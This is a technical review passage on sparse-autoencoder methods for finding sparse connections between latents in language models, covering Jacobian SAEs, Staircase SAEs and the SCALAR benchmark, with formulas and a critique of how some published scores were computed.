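A milder way to discourage dense connections is to allow them all but penalise strong ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) do this for a single MLP. Their method, Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs), trains two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, and penalises how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes. Dunefsky and colleagues had avoided such pairs because the effect of one latent on another varies with the text. Farnik and colleagues keep the pair but train it so that few of those effects are large.

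### A function from latents to latents

Let $f$ be the MLP, with input $x$ and output $y$, and let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the activations of the two SAEs' latents. With $e$ for an encoder, $d$ for a decoder and $\tau_k$ for TopK, the function from input latents to output latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

It runs from right to left. TopK keeps the $k$ largest input activations, the first SAE's decoder turns them into a vector, the MLP transforms that vector, and the second SAE's encoder turns the result into output activations. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of this function:

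$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_{s,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

If $J_{ij}$ is 0.4, raising input latent $j$ by a tiny amount raises output latent $i$ by 0.4 times that amount, with the other inputs held fixed. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of each SAE's reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs train independently in the ordinary way.

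At first the researchers ran the MLP on the input SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Early in training that reconstruction was meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from, and every change in the input SAE disturbed the output SAE. They then gave the MLP its real input instead. Drori's vanilla pass deals with the same problem.

### From a billion derivatives to a thousand

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But with $k = 32$, only 32 latents are active on each side, so at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries per token are nonzero. An inactive output latent has a derivative of zero because a tiny change in the input doesn't bring it into the top 32. The TopK at the start of $f_s$ sets the derivatives with respect to inactive input latents to zero as well. It doesn't change any activations,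 since $s_x$ already has only 32 nonzero entries.

Automatic differentiation would still need 32 backward passes to fill in the 1,024 entries. For MLPs like those in GPT-2 and Pythia, the chain rule gives all of them at once:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W^{\text{enc}}_y\,W_2\big)\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1\,W^{\text{dec}}_x\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two matrices, $z$ holds the inputs to its neurons, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the neurons' activation function. The encoder and decoder matrices contain only the rows and columns of active latents. Multiplying by the slopes only rescales each neuron's row, so the calculation needs three matrix multiplications, one for each bracket and one to combine them.

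The bracketed terms are virtual weights, from input latents to neurons and from neurons to output latents. They are the same for every text, and only the slopes vary. Suppose an input latent reaches an output latent through two neurons, with products of virtual weights of 0.6 and −0.5. If the neurons' slopes are 1.0 and 0.1 on one token, the derivative is 0.55. If they are 0.2 and 1.0 on another, it is −0.38. The input latent can therefore excite the output latent on one token and inhibit it on another.

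Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs each for JSAE pairs and single standard SAEs on Pythia-70M, using 100 million tokens and one consumer GPU. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and a standard SAE took 33. Two standard SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 9 per cent to training time. JSAEs also don't need the table of every possible connection that makes learned masks use so much memory.

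Restricting the calculation to active latents, though, leaves out connections in which an input latent keeps an output latent switched off. The derivative between the two is zero, so the penalty doesn't apply to the connection and a researcher won't see it in the Jacobian. Filters based on co-activation miss inhibitory connections for much the same reason.

### Results on the Pythia models

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, 300 million training tokens and $k = 32$. JSAEs had far fewer large derivatives than standard SAEs in all three models. Raising $\lambda$ reduced the number further and did little harm up to a point. The best compromise was a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and about 1 for the smallest. Above 1, reconstruction got clearly worse, and so did the language model's predictions when the reconstructions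 replaced its real activations.

Nearly all of this damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the Jacobian depends on the input SAE's decoder vectors and the output SAE's encoder vectors. Training keeps those decoder vectors at length one, so the penalty can only change their direction. The encoder vectors have no fixed length, and shrinking them lowers the penalty directly, but it also makes the output latents less active and the reconstruction worse.

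JSAE latents seem to be about as interpretable as standard SAE latents, since the two scored about the same on an automated test. In this test, one language model describes a latent from the texts on which it is most active, and another uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on highlighted tokens. The result is only modestly reassuring, because earlier work by some of the same researchers found that SAEs score about as well on randomly initialised transformers as on trained ones. The test also assesses latents individually, whereas JSAEs are meant to make the connections between latents easier to understand.

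The researchers looked at the connections between the pairs of latents with the largest average derivatives. In one pair from the 410-million-parameter model, both latents respond to tokens such as "didn" and "isn" just before "'t". The derivative is about 0.39 and the input activation is typically about 19, so if the relationship is linear, the input contributes about 7.4. The output activation is between 6 and 7, so this one input is practically enough to account for it on those texts. But both latents represent the same feature, so the connection is little help in understanding what the MLP computes.

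In another pair, the example texts all contain the word "there", and the derivative is about 0.33. On one of these texts, the input latent's activation never exceeds 0.6, so it contributes at most 0.2, while the output latent reaches 4.7. On another, the input latent reaches 7.6 and can contribute up to 2.5. Because a derivative measures sensitivity, it can be large even when the input latent contributes almost nothing to the output latent on a given text. In a small sample from Pythia-70M, most correlations between derivatives and the activations of the latents they connect were only about 0.1.

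Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a subtle problem and leave it to later work. A commenter on Farnik's announcement of the paper wrote that it would be much more compelling with a clear win on some interpretability measure or a convincing example, and Farnik agreed.

### Sparser, or only smaller

Training never makes the Jacobian entries for active latents exactly zero, so the researchers measured sparsity by counting entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01. This count also falls if every entry shrinks. For example, a latent with derivatives of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.02 has three entries above 0.01, but multiplying them all by 0.4 leaves only one, although the pattern of dependence hasn't changed. This is a concern because an L1 penalty does shrink entries.

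To check whether the penalty made the Jacobian sparser or only smaller, Farnik and colleagues treated it as one long list of numbers and compared its $L_p$ norms, $(\sum|J_{ij}|^p)^{1/p}$. The largest entries dominate the norm more as $p$ increases. For example, if a Jacobian has one entry of 1 and nine of 0.1, halving all ten halves every norm. Reducing only the nine small entries to 0.01 lowers the $L_1$ norm from 1.9 to 1.09 but leaves the $L_4$ norm at almost exactly 1. In Pythia-70M, the penalty reduced the norms with low $p$ much more than those with high $p$, so the Jacobian had become slightly smaller but mainly sparser. The researchers also tried about a dozen other penalties and slightly preferred SCAD, which levels off for large entries and so does less to shrink strong connections.

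The same concern affects the control experiment, in which the researchers randomised the language model's weights and trained new dictionaries on it. For both standard SAEs and JSAEs, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained model than in the random one, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained model. The researchers conclude that sparse computation is at least partly learned, and that JSAEs capture it.

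Another commenter objected that training might only have made the MLP's output smaller. If the trained MLP were the random one multiplied by a small constant, every derivative would shrink and the Jacobian would look sparser by the threshold count. The comparison of norms doesn't rule this out, because it compares dictionaries with and without the penalty on a trained model. The commenter suggested measures that are unaffected by scale, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. Stretching the model's activations along a single feature's direction would change even these, since it enlarges some derivatives and not others. Farnik agreed with much of this, thought that dividing by the $L_4$ norm or the largest entry was more promising than dividing by $L_2$, and said the control was not a central claim of the paper. I think the control is suggestive, but the size of the difference between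 trained and random models is hard to interpret without a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

### How well a derivative predicts a large change

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change. An output latent could barely respond to small changes in an input but respond strongly to a large one, so a real connection could have a near-zero Jacobian entry. Sparse dependence implies a sparse Jacobian, but the converse may not hold.

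Farnik and colleagues varied one input latent while holding the others fixed, and plotted the activation of one output latent. Of 10,000 such curves, 88 per cent were straight lines over the range where activations normally fall. Another 10 per cent had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat at zero and then jumping to a straight line, and 2 per cent had some other shape. The share of straight lines was higher for JSAEs than for standard SAEs, so the penalty apparently also favours input and output features whose relationship through the MLP is closer to linear.

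In a larger test, they subtracted 1 from an input activation, a large change, since the median was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs of latents, the derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. Most of the exceptions, about 2 per cent of all pairs, had a near-zero derivative but changed a lot. In these cases the output latent was close to its cut-off, and subtracting 1 from the input switched it off.

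A rate of 2 per cent is not negligible, because each input latent is paired with 32 active output latents. If a change to the input switches off the output in 2 per cent of pairs, independently of one another, the chance that it switches off at least one output is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48 per cent. Under TopK, when one latent switches off, another usually becomes active. The test couldn't count these replacements because it sampled only pairs whose output latent was already active.

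Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured these switches in five public pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models. Each pair spanned a whole transformer block, whereas a JSAE pair spans a single MLP. Setting one upstream latent to zero changed which downstream latents were active in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. On average, the latents that entered or left the active set accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change. For one pair on Pythia-70M, Li compared two predictions of the downstream activations, scored so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Using derivatives and keeping the original set of active latents gave a median error of 0.739. Adding the same predicted changes to all the pre-activations and reapplying TopK gave 0.121.

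So the derivatives predicted the pre-activations mostly correctly, and the error came from ignoring the cut-off. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent's activation rises continuously from zero instead of jumping, the error was only 0.075 even without reselecting the active latents. JSAEs use TopK partly because it conveniently keeps the number of possibly nonzero derivatives at 1,024 for every token.

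It is less clear that the switches matter to the language model. Li also wrote the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The prediction with the new selection had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the original selection. The latents that swap in and out change the reconstruction substantially, but a change in the reconstruction error largely cancels this. Many of the switches may therefore come from how a TopK dictionary divides up an activation and have little effect on what the model does next.

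### One strong input per token, three over all tokens

Drori describes a JSAE's connections as sparse in a weak sense. Unlike a mask, the penalty lets weaker inputs keep some effect, and the few strong inputs can differ from token to token.

Take an output latent with three input latents, P, Q and R, and these invented derivatives on three tokens:

| Input latent | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Largest value |
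|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Inputs above 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On each token the output latent has one strong input, but an explanation for all three tokens has to list three.

The JSAE penalty doesn't distinguish this case from one where the same input is strong on every token. The derivatives in the table add up to 1.56. If P were the strong input on all three tokens, with derivatives of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, and Q and R stayed at 0.01, the total would again be 1.56. A mask penalty would be three times higher in the table's case, which needs three open connections instead of one. So if P, Q and R are narrow versions of the same feature, only the mask penalty rewards replacing them with one broader latent.

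The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.005 every input counts on every token, at 0.1 the output latent has three inputs over all tokens, and at 0.45 it has two. With Drori's masks, the comparable choice is the weight of the mask penalty, which is set before training rather than after.

Farnik and colleagues give statistics for pairs of latents active together, which we can use to estimate how much real JSAE connections change from token to token. In the two smaller models, the derivative for a typical pair varied between tokens by about a quarter of its average size. In the 410-million-parameter model, it varied by about two fifths. These figures are rough, since the median pair was active together only two to six times in the sample. Still, they suggest that a pair's connection has a fairly stable strength whenever both latents are active, and that the strong inputs change mainly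 because different latents are active. If so, averaging the derivatives would give a reasonable list of fixed connections from a JSAE, but the list's length would be a problem because the training doesn't limit it.

The weak inputs on a single token may matter less than they do in ordinary dictionaries. In the 410-million-parameter model, the median pair has an average derivative of about 0.0007. Thirty-one such inputs, each with an activation of 2.5, would contribute about 0.05 if they all had the same sign, compared with 7.4 in the "didn" example. However, pairs that are often active together may have larger derivatives than the median.

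The inputs that matter on at least one text have a formal counterpart in Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*. They study the recovery of hidden variables $z$ from observations $x = g(z)$, and define the dependency structure as

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}(z) \neq 0 \text{ for some } z\Big\}$$

This is the union over all inputs, like the last column of the table but with a threshold of exactly zero. They prove that a model which fits the data perfectly and has no more dependencies than the true process must have the true dependency structure, up to relabelling. Sparse connections would therefore help find the right features, which would be a reason to prefer them even for someone who doesn't care about readability.

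The theorem doesn't cover JSAEs. It assumes that $g$ is smooth and loses no information, and that the hidden variables can take any combination of values, but dictionary latents are mostly zero and far outnumber the dimensions of the activations they describe. The theorem also requires the derivatives to vary sufficiently between inputs, which fits poorly with an MLP that is nearly linear between latents. Finally, it concerns the size of the union, whereas Farnik's penalty and the one in Zheng and colleagues' image experiments are both L1 penalties on the derivatives. In those experiments, penalising the derivatives did better than penalising the hidden variables' activations in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs.

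### Beyond a single MLP

A JSAE pair covers one MLP. It doesn't connect latents in different layers or follow information through attention, so it can't provide a circuit for a whole model. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that JSAEs could not be trained effectively across entire transformer blocks.

Many newer language models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together. Farnik and colleagues expect their formula to be fairly easy to adapt, but Dunefsky commented that sparse connections may be harder to find in such models. There is some evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs, and JSAEs might have the same trouble. The multiplication can also make the effect of one input depend more on the others, so the linearity results from Pythia may not carry over.

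A commenter on *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* had tried to extend the idea to every layer at once. The plan was to train all the dictionaries on next-token prediction with one of two penalties:

$$\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial a_j}\right| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i,j}\left|a_j\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of an upstream latent and $a_i$ that of a downstream one. The first penalises sensitivity, as JSAEs do. The second penalises attribution, an estimate of how much the upstream latent actually contributes. With the earlier "there" example, the second penalty would be small on the text where the input is barely active, and the first would be the same on both texts.

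The commenter considered a penalty on attributions closer to the real computation but expected a penalty on derivatives to do more against feature absorption. If a "cow" latent has absorbed the role of an "animal" latent on texts about cows, later latents need connections to both. But "animal" is off on those texts, so its attribution is zero and only a penalty on derivatives could count its connection. JSAEs would not count it either, because the TopK at the start of $f_s$ sets the derivatives of inactive inputs to zero. This makes their calculation practical but also removes the pressure against absorption.

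The commenter didn't get far with the project and called it "insanely computationally prohibitive". Each active downstream latent needs its own backward pass, because there is no short formula for derivatives that pass through several layers and attention. With 12 dictionaries and 16 active latents in each, a rough estimate is up to 192 backward passes per token position, even in a model as small as Pythia-70M. Training would then have to differentiate the resulting penalty again. Drori thought the approach was reasonable to try, but preferred masks because they make the forward pass exactly sparse and give fixed virtual weights for studying global circuits.

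## Sharing features between layers, and scoring how few connections suffice

Masks and penalties act on the connections between latents. Another way to reduce the number of connections is to change the dictionaries so that later layers reuse features learned by earlier layers.

Many connections between neighbouring layers exist only because two dictionaries divide the same information differently. Suppose a model detects plural nouns early and leaves that information in the residual stream. One layer's SAE represents it with five narrow latents, and the next layer's SAE uses five others that divide the plurals differently. Up to 25 connections then link the two sets, even though the model hasn't changed the information. If the second SAE used the same five latents as the first, about five connections would be enough.

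Some features do persist from one layer to the next. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. Fewer than half of the latents met this strict standard, and only about a fifth did in the later layers. The researchers note that the copies take up room in each dictionary without adding information, and they expected that SAEs spanning several layers could be more efficient. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single SAE trained on the residual stream of every layer, so that all layers share one dictionary. It reconstructs about as well as separate SAEs, and over a large sample of tokens its latents tend to be active at several layers.

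### A dictionary that grows with depth

Staircase SAEs, which Fillingham and colleagues introduced in November 2025, share features but leave room for new ones. The first layer's dictionary has a block of $n$ latents. The second layer's dictionary contains that block and a new one, the third contains both and another, and so on. At layer $i$, latent $j$ has the pre-activation

$$h^i_j = w_j \cdot \big(x^i - b^i_{\text{dec}}\big) + b^i_{j}, \qquad j \le n\,i$$

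where $x^i$ is the model's activation at that layer. The encoder vector $w_j$ has no layer index because every layer that contains the latent uses the same one, and the same goes for its decoder vector. The two biases belong to the layer. If an early latent is useless at layer 4, training can make its bias there strongly negative, which switches it off at layer 4 and nowhere else. Switching off all the old blocks in this way gives back a set of ordinary separate SAEs, so the design can represent anything that separate SAEs of width $n$ can.

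The main experiments use a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions and each block has 512 latents, so the dictionaries grow from 512 latents at the first position to 2,560 at the last. The five dictionaries have only about 1.5 per cent more parameters than five separate SAEs of width 512, and the extra parameters are all biases. For a given number of parameters, the Staircase SAEs degraded the model's predictions the least.

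At any one layer, 55 to 75 per cent of the active latents came from earlier blocks. This reuse depended on letting later layers adjust the earlier blocks. When each layer could train only its own block, later layers hardly used the latents from earlier blocks, and the dictionaries did worse than separate SAEs. A shared latent is therefore partly a compromise between layers. A latent active at layer 4 may have been off at layer 2 on the same token, so its activity at layer 4 doesn't establish that the feature persisted from layer 2.

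Staircase SAEs encourage few connections but don't restrict which ones are allowed. They have no mask, and their loss measures only reconstruction, so an upstream latent can affect any downstream latent. They also have more possible connections than separate SAEs do. Two separate SAEs of width 512 have 262,144, whereas the last two Staircase dictionaries, with 2,048 and 2,560 latents, have 5.2 million. The hope is that far fewer will matter.

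### The SCALAR benchmark step by step

Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark called SCALAR (Sparse Connectivity Assessment of Latent Activation Relationships) to find out how many connections matter. It keeps only the strongest connections between an upstream and a downstream dictionary and measures how much the model's predictions change.

First it ranks the connections. Let $v$ be the upstream activations on some token and $f_\ell(v)$ the activation of downstream latent $\ell$, which one gets by decoding $v$, running the model from the first dictionary's position to the second's, and encoding the result. Integrated gradients give upstream latent $j$ the score

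$$s_{\ell j} = v_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial v_j}(t\,v)\,dt$$

This score is the upstream latent's activation, $v_j$, times the average derivative as all the upstream activations rise together from zero to their actual values. If $v_j$ is 4 and the derivatives at five points along the way are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.3 and the score is 1.2. Using only the final derivative would give 2.0, because it ignores the first two points, where the upstream latent had no effect. The researchers also use five points, and take the root mean square of the scores over 576 samples of text. Like a Jacobian, the ranking can miss inhibitory connections.

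In the second step, SCALAR keeps the $n$ highest-ranked connections, for a chosen $n$, and removes the rest. It then computes each downstream latent separately. It sets to zero every upstream latent with no remaining connection to that downstream latent, decodes the rest, runs the part of the model between the two dictionaries, and records the downstream latent's activation. A downstream latent with no connections left is set to zero. This is close to Drori's masked pass, but SCALAR takes its mask from a ranking made after training and runs the real model between the dictionaries, so the signal can pass through neurons or attention with nothing frozen.

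Next, the downstream latents go back into the model, and SCALAR measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the untouched model. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. SCALAR averages it over token positions and 50 prompts. Repeating this for 35 values of $n$ from 1 to 262,144 gives a curve of divergence against the number of connections.

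The absolute score is the area under that curve, and the relative score divides the area by the number of possible connections $E$:

$$S_{\text{abs}} = \int_1^{n_{\max}} \text{KL}(n)\,dn, \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_{\text{abs}}}{E}$$

Lower is better for both scores. Having both helps because either can be misleading alone. Adding latents that are never active lowers the relative score by raising $E$, and a small dictionary with dense connections can get a low absolute score.

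### Most of the area lies where there are many connections

The 35 values of $n$ are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the area counts every connection equally. With 512 downstream latents, an average of 20 connections each makes 10,240 in total, which is less than 4 per cent of the width of the curve. Drori expected clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections per latent, so on that view the other 96 per cent of the width covers circuits too dense to be of interest.

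In that dense region, much of the divergence comes from poor reconstruction, which would remain even if nothing were cut. To account for this, Fillingham and colleagues provide a variant of the score that compares each cut circuit with the uncut pair of dictionaries instead of the original model. For ordinary TopK SAEs around the last MLP, the score drops from about 135,000 to 39,000, so most of the ordinary score there seems to reflect reconstruction error rather than the number of connections.

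The variant also has a loophole, since a pair of dictionaries that reconstructed nothing would score perfectly because cutting its connections would change nothing. Jacobian SAEs with a strong penalty partly exploit this. At the third MLP, the strongest penalty tried cut the variant score by 91 per cent but raised the ordinary score from 157,000 to 403,000. A single number can't separate the two effects. Reporting the divergence at, say, 5, 10 and 20 connections per latent would at least show whether a readable circuit is accurate.

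### Replacing layernorm for Jacobian SAEs

SCALAR was also meant to compare Staircase SAEs with the Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) of Farnik and colleagues, which penalise the derivatives between latents. Their formula covers only the MLP, but a feedforward block also has a layernorm before the MLP and a skip connection that adds the block's input to the MLP's output. The skip connection is easy to include because it contributes a product of encoder and decoder vectors. Layernorm is harder because each of its outputs depends on every coordinate of its input. For 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small, it has about 600 million derivatives, compared with 0.8 million for a function that treats each coordinate separately.

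Fillingham and colleagues judged the larger table too expensive to compute at every training step. They fine-tuned their toy model to use a substitute called Dynamic Tanh:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens for large values. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this function in *Transformers without Normalization* after noticing that layernorms in trained transformers have much the same overall effect as tanh, squashing extreme values and leaving most others nearly in proportion. They used it to train language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from scratch, and the final losses were within 0.01 of those with standard normalisation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports still better results from a similar S-shaped function, in fields such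 as image generation and DNA modelling.

With the substitute, the derivatives between active latents across the whole block are

$$J^{\text{active}} = W^{\text{enc}}_y\Big(I + W_2\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\,W_1\,\text{diag}\big(\text{DyT}'(\hat x)\big)\Big)W^{\text{dec}}_x$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The rest is the earlier formula with one more diagonal matrix, and multiplying by that matrix takes almost no compute.

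The replacement is convenient but doesn't look strictly necessary. Leaving out its learned scale, the derivative of layernorm at one position is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} - \tfrac{1}{d}\,u\,u^{\top}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the input's coordinates, and $u$ is the normalised input. That is a diagonal matrix minus two products of single vectors. One can multiply it by the active decoder vectors directly and never store the large table.

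Removing layernorm also appeals to anyone who wants sparse connections, because freezing its scale ignores the dense dependence that runs through it without removing that dependence. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, froze the scale in GPT-2 small to estimate each attention head's direct effect on the correct next token, and the estimates were off by an average of 49 per cent of the true effect.

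They then removed the layernorms permanently, replacing the varying scale with a fixed average one layernorm at a time and fine-tuning the model after each step. This made the estimates exact, since nothing nonlinear remained between a head and the output. The loss rose by 0.03 to 0.1 nats across the four sizes of GPT-2 on text resembling their training data, but the largest model became wildly overconfident on a few unusual sequences. Dynamic Tanh, by contrast, is still nonlinear, so the effect of one latent still depends on the others that share its coordinates.

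Attention is a bigger obstacle than layernorm. Its output at one position depends on all the earlier positions, and the full table of derivatives for 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small would have about 600 billion entries. This is why JSAEs could not be trained across whole transformer blocks. Staircase SAEs need no derivatives, so they can be placed anywhere in the residual stream.

### How much Jacobian SAEs improved

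Although Fillingham and colleagues worked out the formula for a whole feedforward block, the JSAE scores they report are for the MLP alone. They tried twelve strengths of the penalty at each of the four MLPs and kept the one with the lowest SCALAR score. This favours JSAEs, since ordinary TopK SAEs had no such choice. Even so, the results vary a lot from layer to layer:

| MLP | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Improvement (%) |
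|---|---|---|---|
| First | 977 | 6,860 | −602 |
| Second | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5 |
| Third | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6 |
| Fourth | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.1 |

Both kinds of dictionary have the same width here, so absolute and relative scores give the same percentages. Both scores in the first row are tiny, so its very poor percentage reflects only a small absolute difference. The researchers suspect that even their weakest penalty was too strong for that layer.

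The paper reports an overall improvement of 8.54 per cent, but this figure comes from an arithmetic error. The scores are listed in units of 10,000 for the first two layers and 100,000 for the last two, and 8.54 comes from adding the listed numbers without converting them, which gives the first two layers ten times too much weight. In common units, the totals are about 348,000 for TopK SAEs and 345,000 for JSAEs, an improvement of about 1 per cent. On this benchmark, JSAEs improve the scores in the middle of the model and worsen them at both ends, with almost no net gain.

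### What the Staircase improvement consists of

The main reported improvements in relative score for Staircase SAEs are 59.67 per cent across feedforward blocks and 63.15 per cent across whole transformer blocks. Both calculations mistakenly add scores that are in different units. Using common units gives improvements of 51.7 and 72.0 per cent.

The divisor is a larger problem. Around a feedforward block, the upstream dictionary has one block of latents and the downstream one has two, so a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair. Around the $i$th transformer block, the dictionaries have $i$ and $i+1$ blocks of latents, so a Staircase pair has $i(i+1)$ times as many, which is 2, 6, 12 and 20 times for the four blocks. But the curve for every pair stops at 262,144 connections.

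Suppose both kinds of dictionary gave a divergence of exactly 0.5 at every number of connections around the fourth block. Both would have the same area, about 131,000. Dividing by 262,144 gives TopK SAEs a relative score of 0.5, while dividing by twenty times that number gives Staircase SAEs 0.025. The relative score would show a 95 per cent improvement even though the two perform identically.

For each pair, one can therefore calculate how much the relative score would have improved if the absolute score had stayed the same, and compare that with the actual change. Positive numbers in the second column mean the absolute score got worse.

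| Stretch of model | Change in absolute score (%) | Improvement in relative score (%) | Improvement from the divisor alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, feedforward block 1 | −55 | 78 | 50 |
| Feedforward block 2 | +2 | 49 | 50 |
| Feedforward block 3 | +7 | 47 | 50 |
| Feedforward block 4 | +10 | 45 | 50 |
| Toy model, transformer block 1 | −7 | 53 | 50 |
| Transformer block 2 | +65 | 73 | 83 |
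| Transformer block 3 | +107 | 83 | 92 |
| Transformer block 4 | +126 | 89 | 95 |

Only the first block in each group beats the figure in the last column. The divisor alone would give an improvement of 50 per cent across all four feedforward blocks and 76.9 per cent across the transformer blocks. The actual improvements were 51.7 and 72.0 per cent, so the divisor can account for nearly all of the gain in the feedforward blocks and more than all of it in the transformer blocks.

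The absolute score is the better guide to how few connections suffice, because the curves are cut off at the same point and it compares the two kinds of dictionary at the same numbers of connections. Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer because Staircase dictionaries have more capacity. That would be reasonable if the curves ran to the full number of connections, since the relative score would then be an average divergence. On the absolute score, Staircase SAEs were clearly better at the first feedforward block, slightly better at the first transformer block, and worse everywhere else. In total, they scored 3 per cent better across feedforward blocks and 64 per cent worse across transformer blocks.

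The researchers could have used a control to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of width. They had already trained ordinary SAEs with 2,560 latents, both separately for each layer and with one set of weights for all layers, but compared them only on reconstruction. Scoring these SAEs with SCALAR would have shown whether wide dictionaries that share features need fewer connections than wide ones that don't.

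### The test on GPT-2 small

The paper also reports scores for three feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 38.7 per cent, which the researchers take as preliminary evidence that the benefit carries over to realistic models. But the number of possible connections had doubled again, which alone would improve the relative score by 50 per cent. The absolute score got worse at all three blocks, by 6, 9 and 56 per cent.

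To save computing time, they used three prompts and only four numbers of connections: 1, 100, 10,000 and a million. Since 99 per cent of the area lies between the last two, the score is practically the average of the divergences at those two points. A TopK dictionary has 24,576 latents, so 10,000 connections is less than one per latent, and a million is about 40. The average came to between 6 and 10 nats, a very large error. For comparison, Kaneko and colleagues found that replacing one layer's activations in the same model with an SAE's full reconstruction shifted its predictions by less than 0.1 nats. The circuits with 10,000 connections may cause most of the error, so the published scores don't show how well 40 connections per latent would do.

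In a separate check, individual latents were no less legible. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from layer 7, human judges preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. They judged latents one at a time and were not asked about connections.

### Training each layer to predict the next

The sparse-to-sparse method of Kaneko and colleagues also aims to make features in neighbouring layers correspond, but it doesn't share any weights. Before the dictionaries learn to predict the next layer's latents, they go through a first phase with 64 active latents per token, in which they predict the next layer's residual stream. The second phase allows only 32 active latents and has the loss

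$$\hat x^{t+1} = W^{t}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{t} + b^{t}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{t} = \Big\|\text{TopK}\big(W^{t+1}_{\text{enc}}\,\hat x^{t+1} + b^{t+1}_{\text{enc}}\big) - z^{t+1}\Big\|^2$$

Here $z^t$ holds the latent activations at layer $t$. The last layer has no successor, so it learns to match the model's output probabilities.

This loss does not limit the number of connections. Suppose a downstream latent needs a pre-activation of 2.0. The loss would be the same whether one upstream latent supplied all of it or 32 active latents supplied 0.0625 each, but a mask penalty would be 32 times higher in the second case. Kaneko and colleagues describe their method as a soft constraint that encourages correspondence. Each encoder still takes the model's full residual stream as input, and the virtual weights become concentrated as a by-product of learning to predict sparse targets.

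One of their control experiments suggests caution about treating concentration as a goal. They dropped the decoding and encoding steps and trained a free table of coefficients from one layer's latents to the next layer's. A latent's top five targets then received 77 per cent of its outgoing weight, averaged over eight models, compared with 54 per cent for the full method. But one layer's pre-activations predicted the next layer's no better than passing the residual stream along unchanged would have, and replacing a layer shifted the model's output by 0.185 nats instead of 0.048. A free table can therefore have a few large entries without describing what the model does. Virtual weights are harder to concentrate because they have to pass through the residual stream, which has a limited number of dimensions.

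Another control comes from Kaneko and colleagues, who trained dictionaries with one encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. Of the eight kinds of dictionary they compared, these had the least concentrated weights and preserved the model's output worst, apparently because one encoder had to work for layers with different requirements. Staircase SAEs avoid some of this problem by adding new latents at each layer, so the result isn't direct evidence against them. But it suggests that giving two layers the same latents is not enough to make the connections between them simple.

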